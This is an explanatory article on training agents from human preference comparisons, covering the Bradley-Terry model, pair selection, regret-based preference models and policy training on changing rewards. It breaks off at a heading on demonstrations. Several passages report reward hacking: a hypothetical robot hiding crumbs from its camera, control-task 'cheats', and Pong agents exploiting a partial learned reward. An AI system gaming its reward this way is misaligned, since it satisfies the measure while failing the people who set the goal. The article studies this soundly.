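# Teaching agents new behaviours with human preference feedback, and testing whether they reach the intended goal

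## Teaching an agent a task that has no written reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays video games, using a person's choices between short clips of its behaviour. The person watches two clips, usually one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A computer uses many such comparisons to learn a numerical score for behaviour, and the agent practises until it scores highly. Researchers had tried versions of the idea on small problems for years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to large neural networks. Chatbot developers later applied the same method to text.

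Preference feedback is attractive because nobody has to write the task down in code. But without a written measure of success, there is no obvious way to test whether the agent does what the person wanted.

### Agents, rewards and simulators

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, such as the joint angles of a robot, and responds with an action, such as a set of motor forces. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. Ordinarily, the environment also supplies a reward after every step, a single number that is high when things go well. One run from a starting position to an end is an episode, and the sum of its rewards, $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$, is the return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

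*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its example. The observation is the picture on the screen, the action is one of a fixed set of moves, and the reward is the points the game awards. The reward function defines the task, so the same agent will learn to do something else if it gets points for something else.

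Most of the experiments take place in a handful of simulated worlds:

- MuJoCo is a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide, and many simulated robots run on it.
- The Arcade Learning Environment gives agents access to some 60 Atari 2600 games, with the game score as the reward.
- The DeepMind Control Suite, which Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, introduced, is a set of MuJoCo tasks with at most 1 point of reward per step and 1,000 steps per episode, so that returns run from 0 to 1,000.
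- Meta-World, from the paper *Meta-World* (2019), consists of 50 tasks, such as pushing an object, for one simulated robot arm.
- Minecraft is a commercial video game in which players gather materials and build things out of blocks, mostly without any score.

The Control Suite and Meta-World are old for the field but still used. *Meta-World+* (2025) overhauls the robot-arm tasks, *METTA* (2026) reports results on three families of them, and *V-Simba* (2026) uses 18 tasks from the Control Suite.

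### Tasks that are easier to recognise than to specify

Some rewards can be written in one line. The Control Suite has a two-dimensional, two-legged runner called Cheetah, and its reward at forward speed $v$, in metres per second, is $\max(0, \min(v/10, 1))$. The reward is 0 when Cheetah stands still or moves backwards, and it reaches its maximum of 1 at 10 metres per second.

Cleaning a table has no such formula. Christiano and colleagues give it as an example, along with scrambling an egg. In both cases, the reward must be a function of what the robot's sensors measure. Nobody can say which combination of camera pixels and joint positions amounts to a clean table, although anyone can see whether a table is clean. An engineer can try a rough substitute, such as the number of crumbs in view of the camera, but then a robot that pushes the crumbs out of view scores as well as one that removes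 them. Researchers use the terms "reward exploitation" and "reward hacking" for behaviour that raises the score in a way the designer did not want.

Even experts designing tasks for simple bodies can write rewards that agents exploit. Tassa and colleagues built a suite of control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a stick figure walk, and found it surprisingly easy to write tasks that an agent could solve by "cheats", meaning strategies quite different from the expected one. They ran several learning algorithms on every task and kept revising the tasks until they were satisfied that the agents had nothing left to exploit.

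In other tasks, a reward is hard to write for different reasons. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarms of robots in mind, where the designer knows what the swarm as a whole should do but not what reward each robot should get. In medicine, a reward function has to assign a number to a patient's death. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, point out that any such number is fairly arbitrary, and that its effect on the resulting policy is hard to work out except by trial and error.

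An engineer who cannot write a reward might demonstrate the task instead. Imitation learning copies the demonstrated actions, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain them. Both need someone who can perform the task with the agent's body, and often nobody can. The humanoid in the Control Suite has 21 joints, and no one can steer them all at once with a joystick. Other tasks have manageable controls but need an expert to use them well. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, mention flying a simulated helicopter, which takes a trained pilot. Demonstration is hardest when the agent's body is unlike a human's, as with a one-legged hopper, because people have no movements of their own to transfer to it.

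Judging a task takes less skill than performing it. Zhang and colleagues give the analogy of a sports coach, who can improve an athlete whose performance the coach could never match. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, an earlier survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), describes a 2018 experiment that supports this. People trained an agent by giving it feedback and also attempted the task themselves, and the agent ended up better at the task than its trainers.

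Judging still takes effort, and Akrour and colleagues (2014) identify two stages at which people struggle. Early in training, every attempt is bad, so the person has little reason to prefer one to another. Late in training, both attempts are good and the difference is small, so mistakes become more likely.

### Intention, oracle reward and learned reward

When a person's comparisons replace a reward function, three different things could define the task. For example, someone might want the Control Suite's humanoid to run.

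The intended behaviour is what that person has in mind, presumably a figure that faces forward and runs more or less as people do. It need not be written down. The oracle reward is a function that the benchmark's designers wrote for the task, here one built around a horizontal speed of 10 metres per second. The agent never receives this reward in preference experiments. Researchers use it to score the finished policy, and often also to answer the comparisons through a simulated teacher, a program that picks the clip with the higher oracle reward. The learned reward is the function that the computer fits to the comparisons, and it is the only one of the three that the agent is trained to maximise.

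Behaviour that earns a high oracle reward can differ from the intended behaviour, as it does for the humanoid. Tassa and colleagues state that many styles of movement solve the task, including running backwards or sideways, and they consider this freedom a feature of the benchmark. A person who wanted a human-looking run would consider a backwards sprint a failure and would prefer a slower figure that faced the right way, even if its return were lower.

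An oracle reward can also depend on things that no human teacher could know about. The MuJoCo tasks in OpenAI Gym, an older collection of benchmarks, subtract points for large motor torques, which do not show up in a video clip. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty before running their experiments because they thought a reward that included it represented human preferences poorly.

The learned reward and the oracle reward can disagree even when the teacher makes no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues showed this with the table-tennis game Pong and a simulated teacher. In one set of runs, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of spreading them out, and the learned reward captured only part of the game. Some of the resulting agents avoided losing points but did not try to score, and they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of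 shots. The humanoid could go wrong in the same way. If the comparisons were collected while it was still falling over, the learned reward would favour being upright over lying on the ground but would reflect almost nothing about running.

How well the learned reward matches the intended behaviour matters most to anyone who wants to use the method. In Q*bert, an Atari game about hopping around a pyramid and recolouring its blocks, human teachers had clear instructions on what counts as good play, but the agent they trained never got past the first level. A simulated teacher, answering from the game score, eventually brought its agent close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing to look at. If so, the human teachers knew the goal, but the learned reward did not capture it. Some wishes cannot be conveyed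 through clips at all. Someone who wants the humanoid to run without straining its motors cannot communicate this by comparing videos, unless the strain is visible in the movement.

### Two ways to judge the result

Christiano and colleagues set out two kinds of evaluation, quantitative and qualitative. Quantitative evaluation applies when a known reward function lies behind the preferences. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for two clips, each a sequence of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, and $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ for a preference for the first. A reward function $r$ generates the preferences if

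$$\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t),$$

that is, if the teacher always prefers the clip with more total reward. An agent that has learned from such a teacher ought to collect a high return under $r$, and ideally almost as high as an agent that trained on $r$ directly. This gives a number, and a benchmark to hold it against.

The condition holds by construction when a simulated teacher answers without error. With people it is an assumption, and the researchers have to do some work to make it plausible. The contractors who judged clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot, were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's central joint moved to the right, and to break near-ties by how high the joint was. Hardly anyone would arrive at that rule just by watching a leg hop, and it is close to an English paraphrase of a reward for forward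 motion. When such an agent scores well, the experiment does show that people can pass on a goal, but somebody had already written that goal as code.

The researchers use qualitative evaluation for tasks where no such $r$ exists. They start from a goal in ordinary language, ask a person how well the agent's behaviour fulfils it, and publish videos so that others can judge. One such goal is a backflip by the same one-legged robot.

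Christiano and colleagues say their method would be useful in practice when a task has no reward function. If a good reward function is available, an engineer can train on it and doesn't need human comparisons. The precise measurements therefore come from tasks that didn't need the method, while the evidence for tasks that do need it is somebody's opinion of a video. Benchmark returns can't show whether success on the first kind of task carries over to the second.

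### Work before 2017

Earlier researchers had also needed a written score to evaluate agents trained without one. Knox and Stone's 2009 system, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), used approval and disapproval where later systems used comparisons. A trainer watched the agent and pressed one of two keys. The program learned to predict the trainer's response to each possible action, and took the action with the best prediction. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while most of the competing algorithms had still learned nothing, though some of those cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. The agents did not use the line count, but the trainers had been told to maximise it, and Knox and Stone used it to grade the outcome. According to the University of Texas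 at Austin's project page, *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, the broad goal was an agent that people could train to do anything, but the researchers kept to tasks with a predefined metric because otherwise they could not have evaluated their methods.

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, introduced comparisons of short clips in 2012. An expert saw two clips that began from the same state and indicated which was closer to the target behaviour. The expert was a program with a hand-designed policy, and the four tasks were small: swinging up a two-link robot, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a bicycle upright. The choice of clips mattered a great deal in some tasks. In the car task, 50 well-chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 500 random ones.

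Akrour and colleagues (2012) had their expert watch each new attempt from start to finish and rank it against the best one so far. A program again supplied the preferences. On the car task and a simulated course of cancer treatment, about 15 rankings were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which was given an expert demonstration. Their 2014 system added a model of the teacher's mistakes. When the system assumed a less competent teacher than it had, the simulated teacher made more errors, because the system learned more slowly and kept presenting attempts that were hard to tell apart. The same paper also tested a physical humanoid robot, Nao, which learned to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand, from 10 rankings in the simpler of two versions of the task.

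These systems could not handle rich observations. The methods of Akrour and colleagues modelled the reward as a weighted sum of a small number of features, and their tasks were simple. With deep neural networks, Christiano and colleagues could fit a reward to raw Atari images, or to bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom, without choosing features by hand.

A deep network may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can watch, so people could comment on only a small part of it. In the 2017 experiments, they gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Using short clips helped to limit the work. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, with less than ten times as much human time.

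## How comparisons of clips become a reward function

The agent needs a reward at every time step, but people judge only a small part of what it does, so a neural network supplies the reward. The network takes an observation and an action and outputs a single number, $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$. Training adjusts the network until its numbers agree with people's answers. Christiano and colleagues used a small network, with two layers of 64 units, for simulated robots. For Atari games they used a convolutional network, a type suited to images, which took the last four frames as input.

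### What the person answers and what the computer stores

The person sees a pair of clips and presses one of four arrow keys to answer that the left is better, the right is better, the two are tied, or they can't tell. Contractors averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so a full experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

The contractors also had written instructions. The general rule was to pick the clip in which better things happen, judging only by events visible in the clip. In Atari games, they were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and how many lives it had left. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, that counted as average play, but dying on screen was definitely bad. Some instructions covered how to weigh good moments against bad ones. In Reacher, where a robot arm has to bring its tip close to a red dot, contractors were to prefer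 a clip in which the tip stayed at an intermediate distance to one in which it was near for a while and far for a while.

The computer stores each answer as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the left and right clips and $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is a pair of weights adding up to 1. "Left" becomes $(1, 0)$, "right" becomes $(0, 1)$ and a tie becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$. A tie is evidence that the two clips deserve about the same total reward, and Christiano and colleagues consider ties informative as long as they aren't too common. If the person answers "can't tell", the computer discards the pair.

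### The Bradley-Terry model

People supply choices and the network supplies rewards, so the computer needs a formula that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. First add up the predicted rewards over each clip:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t).$$

The model then gives the probability that the person prefers the first clip:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

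The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Each sum gives every moment of the clip equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care whether something good happens early or late.

Suppose the network's predicted rewards sum to 3.0 for the left clip and 2.0 for the right one. Then $e^{3} \approx 20.1$ and $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, so the predicted probability that the left clip is preferred is $20.1/27.5 \approx 0.73$.

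The network learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the stored answers:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big( \mu_1 \log p + \mu_2 \log (1 - p) \big).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of "left" for a pair, and the sum runs over all stored comparisons.

The table shows how much each possible answer adds for the example pair. The last column includes an adjustment for careless answers, explained below, which lowers the predicted probability of "left" from 0.73 to 0.71.

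| Answer | Stored weights | Loss | Loss if 10% of answers are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0) | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Right | (0, 1) | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Can't tell | not stored | none | none |

An answer that the network did not expect produces a higher loss and a larger correction. If the answer is "left", the correction widens the gap between the two sums and is proportional to $1 - 0.73 = 0.27$. If the answer is "right", the correction works in the opposite direction and is proportional to 0.73. After a tie, training narrows the gap, and the loss for that pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the sums are equal.

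A comparison doesn't show which moment made a clip better, so the correction to the predicted reward applies equally to every time step in the clip. If a person prefers a clip in which a robot stumbles and then recovers, the predicted reward for the stumble rises too. The network can learn to predict a lower reward for stumbles only because they also appear in clips that people reject.

### Coping with few answers and careless ones

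Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A neural network can memorise that many comparisons without learning anything that carries over to new clips, so they added to the basic method in several ways.

The learned reward came from an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each network learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. The networks' outputs were then put on a common scale and averaged to give the reward.

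For each network, they also held out a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons, about 37%, and checked how well the network predicted them. To discourage memorising, they used $\ell_2$ regularisation, which penalises large network weights. The program adjusted the strength of this penalty during training to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on training comparisons. A higher ratio suggests the network is memorising, and a lower one suggests the penalty is too strong for the network to fit the training comparisons. In some tasks they added dropout, which switches off random units during training. These measures help the network predict answers it hasn't seen, but they don't guarantee a good policy. Researchers use the term reward misidentification for cases where a reward predicts held-out comparisons well but yields a poor policy.

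The last addition deals with mistakes. The plain formula implies that people almost never err when the difference between two clips is large, but people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to

$$0.9 \, \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + 0.05.$$

This hardly matters in the example above, but it does when two clips have predicted sums of 12 and 2. The plain formula gives a vote for the clip with the lower sum a probability of about 0.00005. That vote adds 10 to the loss, so a single mistaken vote can distort the reward. The adjusted formula gives every answer a probability of at least 0.05, so no vote can add more than 3.0.

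Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried a related correction in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods. They softened the stored answers, changing $(1, 0)$ to $(0.95, 0.05)$, and trained a simulated two-legged walker with a simulated teacher that answered wrongly 10% of the time. The gains were marginal. But softening the answers doesn't cap the loss from a single mistake, so the result is only weak evidence about the 2017 version.

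### Why the scale of the reward stays open

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward. If the network adds 5 to the reward at every step, the totals for two 25-step clips both rise by 125. The difference between the totals stays the same, so the predicted preference doesn't change.

The answers constrain the size of the rewards, but only relative to how consistent the person is. Doubling all rewards in the example would raise the gap from 1.0 to 2.0 and the predicted probability of "left" from 0.73 to 0.88. The B-Pref benchmark represents consistency as a number $\beta$ that multiplies the summed rewards, with $\beta = 0$ for a teacher who answers at random and very large values for one who never errs. Rewards of $r$ with $\beta = 2$ give the same predictions as rewards of $2r$ with $\beta = 1$. A large gap in learned reward might therefore mean that one clip is far better,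 or only that people reliably notice a small difference. If the teacher never makes mistakes, larger rewards always fit the answers a little better, and only regularisation stops them from growing.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *UBP2* that training can at best find one of a class of reward functions that produce the same answers. They call the result a proxy reward and do not claim to have recovered the true one.

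Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it can disrupt the algorithm searching for it. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the learned reward to an average of zero and rescaled it to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues also used 0.05, a value they found by trial, and repeated the normalisation every 100,000 steps. They describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the scale of its rewards. Because the learned reward is normalised, a learned return of 500 means nothing by itself, and two training runs can't be ranked by their learned returns.

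The choice of zero point is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but it can reverse the task when their lengths differ, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, which ends the episode. Its best policy is to reach the goal as quickly as possible. Adding 2 to every reward gives the agent +1 per step, so it should stay away from the goal for as long as possible. Comparisons of equally long clips cannot distinguish these two reward functions. Knox and colleagues found that learning failed catastrophically in their small grid worlds unless they corrected for this.

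Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from all their tasks, though they give a different reason. They wanted the agent to learn only from comparisons, and an episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals information about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed-length episodes became common practice partly because the zero point is undetermined.

### Clips against frames, and comparisons against scores

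Why ask people to compare clips, when they could compare still images or simply give marks? Christiano and colleagues tested both alternatives.

When a simulated teacher compared single frames instead of 1.5-second clips on the robot tasks, the agent would have needed significantly more comparisons to get equally good results. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to judge each one. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clip in this range. In Atari games, longer clips were also often easier to judge because they gave more context.

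To test scores as an alternative to comparisons, the researchers had the simulated teacher report the exact total reward of each clip and trained the network to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards there vary widely in size, which makes exact values hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires getting the order right. In the Atari experiments, the researchers had clipped the game rewards, which left little more than their sign. Scores and comparisons gave quite different results there, but which one did better varied by game.

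People find it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them, which is the main reason for using comparisons. This test doesn't capture that advantage because its feedback came from a program that reports exact totals. With human teachers, scores would probably have done worse than they did here.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Comparisons carry little information, which Ibarz and colleagues put at a few hundred bits per hour of human work. Ideally, people would be asked only about pairs whose answers are likely to improve the agent. Calculating this exactly would mean predicting how the policy would change after every possible answer to every possible question, so researchers use simpler rules to choose pairs.

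- Uniform choice picks pairs at random.
- Disagreement picks pairs on which the networks of an ensemble make different predictions. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those with the highest variance.
- Entropy, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, added to the other two, picks pairs for which the predicted probability is close to 0.5.

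Choosing pairs by disagreement can give different results from choosing them by entropy. If three networks predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a pair, they disagree strongly, and the person's answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three predict 0.5, entropy is at its highest but the networks agree. The two clips may be equally good, in which case the person will confirm what the networks already predict.

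The evidence is mixed on whether choosing clips by disagreement works better than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement throughout their main experiments, but when they replaced it with random choice, they found that disagreement had made performance worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on nine Atari games with demonstrations as well as comparisons, went back to uniform random choice because disagreement had not improved results and had slowed down the training of the reward.

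B-Pref reports a more favourable result. It trained a four-legged robot, Quadruped, with the PEBBLE algorithm, and both disagreement and entropy led to higher returns than uniform choice. A rule that spreads the questions over as many different situations as possible did not help. With a simulated teacher that could declare ties, the two uncertainty rules received more ties than the other rules and still produced better agents. So a pair can be worth asking about even if the teacher judges the two clips about equal.

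More recent work uses other criteria to choose which pairs to show. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, object that uncertainty rules often select clips in which the robot barely moves. The networks' predictions for such clips are uncertain, but people also find them hard to judge. SENIOR instead selects pairs that show the robot arm clearly moving in different directions. On six Meta-World tasks, adding the method to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%. Part of that gain comes from a bonus that SENIOR gives the agent for exploring. In a separate test without the bonus, built on another algorithm, the selection rule still did better than choosing pairs by disagreement.

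UBP2 favours pairs for which the networks' predictions are uncertain and the predicted reward is high. This concentrates questions on behaviour that the agent is likely to adopt. On difficult Meta-World tasks, UBP2 consistently outperformed selecting pairs by disagreement or by entropy. Across ten tasks, switching off its selection method lowered the average success rate over training from 76% to 69%.

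Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, borrow from the statistical theory of experimental design. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Akrour's group did before 2017. Each pair then corresponds to a vector $x$, the difference between the features of the two attempts, and the algorithm greedily picks pairs that maximise

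$$\log \det \Big( V + \sum_x x x^\top \Big),$$

where the matrix $V$ summarises the pairs it has already asked about. In effect, it looks for pairs that differ in ways the earlier pairs did not. It also collects its questions in batches, so that several people could answer at the same time. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, this version reached the highest return of the three that the researchers compared, and needed far fewer comparisons.

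All three of these experiments used simulated teachers, which is a particular problem for SENIOR because its central claim is that its pairs are easier for people to judge. Every pair is equally easy for a program that reads off the oracle reward. SENIOR's performance dropped sharply when Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong. If people make fewer errors on clips with visible movement, the benefit with human teachers could therefore be larger than the simulations suggest, but somebody would have to measure it.

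### Do people add up rewards?

Everything so far assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues think this is a poor description of how people judge behaviour. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to hit the wall swerves and gets away with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

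They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \Big),$$

that is, what the agent could have achieved from the start of the clip, minus what it collected and what it can still achieve. The probability of preferring the first clip follows the same curve as before, with $\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)$ in place of the difference in sums.

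Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step and starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the standard model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either clip. The regret of the first clip is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$ and that of the second is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$, which gives a 98% chance that the person prefers the first.

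When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues use a version of regret that compares the expected results of the agent's actions with those of the best actions. An agent that makes the right decision then has zero regret, even if it is unlucky.

The choice of preference model affects what an agent can learn from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if, given infinitely many comparisons of all possible pairs of clips, every best-fitting reward function has the same optimal policies as the one that generated the comparisons. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the summed-reward model is not always identifiable.

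A learned reward can fit every comparison perfectly and still yield the wrong policy. In one counterexample, an agent chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky action that wins 11 half the time and loses 10 half the time. The risky action has an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent should take it. If the learned reward is identical except that it puts the win at 9, the risky action's expected reward becomes −0.5, and the best policy under that reward is to play safe. A teacher who always prefers the larger sum would give the same comparisons under both rewards, ranking winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing.

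The proof assumes a teacher who never makes mistakes. If people erred exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, we could infer the value of a win from how often they erred. If a win is worth 11, they would prefer the clip of playing safe over the clip of winning in about one of every 60,000 comparisons, and if it is worth 9, in about one of every 8,100. No practical experiment could detect this difference, especially if people also sometimes press the wrong key.

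Knox and colleagues have a second counterexample that involves no chance. Suppose an agent can end its episode at once for a reward of −10, or take a two-step route with the same negative reward at each step. The longer route is better if each step gives −4, for a total of −8, but worse if each step gives −6, for a total of −12. If the clips are one step long, a person who judges by summed reward will prefer a step on the longer route to ending at once in both cases, so their comparisons can't show which route is better. Longer clips would solve this case, but for any fixed clip length there is a similar task with the same problem.

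The regret model avoids the problem in the gambling example only if people judge clips in an unusual way. When taking the risk is the right decision, they have to prefer a clip in which the agent gambles and loses 10 to one in which it plays safe. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is worded. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only the events in the clip, which pushed them towards judging outcomes.

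To find out how people compare clips, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online for a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses along the way. Participants learned these values and practised driving, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

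The regret model predicted the answers better. Its average loss on held-out comparisons was 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer people chose, and the summed-reward model about 54%. The improvement is real, but both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started, which the summed-reward model cannot account for.

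With about 180 comparisons or more, the regret model and the summed-reward model both led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model nearly always did slightly better. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model reached that level more often. The researchers had also collected a second round of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model. Without that round, the summed-reward model produced policies worse than random driving.

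This is good evidence that people look beyond the sum of rewards in a clip, at least in a game where they can see the whole map and know what everything is worth. It is weaker evidence about a robot learning to do a backflip, where few people could say what the best next movement would be. The regret model also takes a lot of computation, because calculating regret requires the best achievable return under every reward considered during fitting, which amounts to solving the reinforcement learning problem repeatedly. Knox and colleagues avoided this by estimating the best return from a set of ready-made policies, in a small world with a simple reward. SENIOR, UBP2 and the method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues still use summed reward.

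Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, accept that people care about where a clip ends but doubt that they can judge regret, since they may not know the optimal policy. In their model, people add up the rewards in the clip and then estimate how well the agent they are watching will do afterwards. This takes less knowledge than judging regret, because someone who doesn't know the best route can still guess that a robot walking away from its goal will continue to do badly.

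The model of Assmus and colleagues also leaves out the starting position, so its rankings can differ from those of the regret model. Suppose again that each step gives a reward of −1. One robot starts three steps from the goal, wastes two steps going back and forth, then heads straight there, for a total of −5. Another starts ten steps away and walks directly to the goal, for a total of −10. If the clips show only the first two steps of each, their model ranks the first robot higher because it will soon arrive, while the regret model ranks the second higher because it made no mistakes. A teacher who wants to reward good decisions should choose the second robot, but a person who is pleased to see a robot near its goal might well choose the first.

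## How a policy is trained on a reward that keeps changing

The agent starts practising long before the reward network has learned what the teacher wants. Each new batch of comparisons changes the rewards the network assigns, so behaviour that earned a high reward early in training can earn a low one later. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for a fixed reward function, so researchers have had to adapt them.

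### The training loop

Preference-based training repeats one cycle:

1. The agent acts in the simulator under its current policy, and the computer records its observations and actions.
2. The computer cuts pairs of short clips from the recordings.
3. A teacher, human or simulated, picks the better clip in each pair.
4. The computer refits the reward network to the comparisons collected so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its return under the refitted reward.
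6. The cycle starts again with the new policy.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel, so the agent kept practising on the latest available reward while people were still judging clips.

People also answered more questions early in training than late. Clips of an untrained agent moving at random made up 500 of the 5,500 comparisons in Atari games and a quarter of all comparisons for the simulated robots. After that, the rate of questions in Atari fell roughly in proportion to $5/(T + 5)$, where $T$ is the number of frames played, in millions. At 5 million frames, people were answering half as many questions per frame as at the start, and at 45 million a tenth as many. The early answers gave the agent a sensible initial reward, and the later ones corrected that reward in situations the agent had only just reached. The Atari reward network also trained on only the latest 3,000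 comparisons, so that clips of early play wouldn't outweigh the new ones.

The later questions matter because a reward network is reliable only for behaviour that resembles the clips it was trained on, and an improving agent starts to behave in ways those clips don't show. This caused the Pong agents' endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues found that a new agent could learn the wrong behaviour from even a well-trained reward network once they stopped updating it.

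### Why old rewards mislead the agent

Reinforcement learning algorithms use the reward for the current step and also estimate, from past experience, how much reward will follow each situation or action.

Suppose a simulated walker has only lain on the floor or knelt. The teacher prefers kneeling, and the learned reward for it settles at 0.8 per step. If the algorithm discounts future rewards by 1% per step, it estimates the value of kneeling forever at $0.8/0.01 = 80$. Then the walker takes its first steps, the teacher prefers those, and the reward for kneeling falls to −0.2. The value of kneeling forever is now −20, but the algorithm keeps making the walker kneel until it has corrected the old estimate using new experience.

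How long the policy takes to train depends on how the algorithm uses experience. An on-policy algorithm learns only from the current policy's latest experience and then discards it, so all its rewards come from a recent version of the reward network. An off-policy algorithm stores experience in a replay buffer and reuses it many times, so it needs much less practice. But an ordinary replay buffer keeps every reward as it was when the agent received it, so one training batch could contain rewards of both 0.8 and −0.2 for the same kneeling movement.

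Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms because the reward keeps changing during training. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the robots. Both algorithms raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected.

A changing reward also makes exploration harder. A policy that has settled on certain actions rarely tries others, so if the reward changes, the agent may never discover that other actions now earn a higher reward. TRPO limits how far the policy can move in one update, which normally keeps it from settling too early. The researchers thought this might not be enough with a changing reward, so they adjusted TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. They tuned no other setting of the reinforcement learning algorithms. Training on the robot tasks was still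 less stable than with the oracle reward, although average performance was similar.

On-policy algorithms need a lot of practice, and Lee and colleagues argue that this also makes them inefficient with human feedback.

### What a random agent shows the teacher

The policy is random at the start of training, so a robot twitches and falls over. Clips of this cover few situations and give the teacher little to choose between. In games where points are rare, a simulated teacher often declares a tie because neither clip contains any points. Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of such ties in Montezuma's Revenge and in Private Eye, a detective game.

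The agent needs a useful reward to reach interesting situations, but the reward network needs clips of those situations to learn a useful reward. Most work since 2017 on training the policy has aimed to get around this problem.

### Starting from demonstrations

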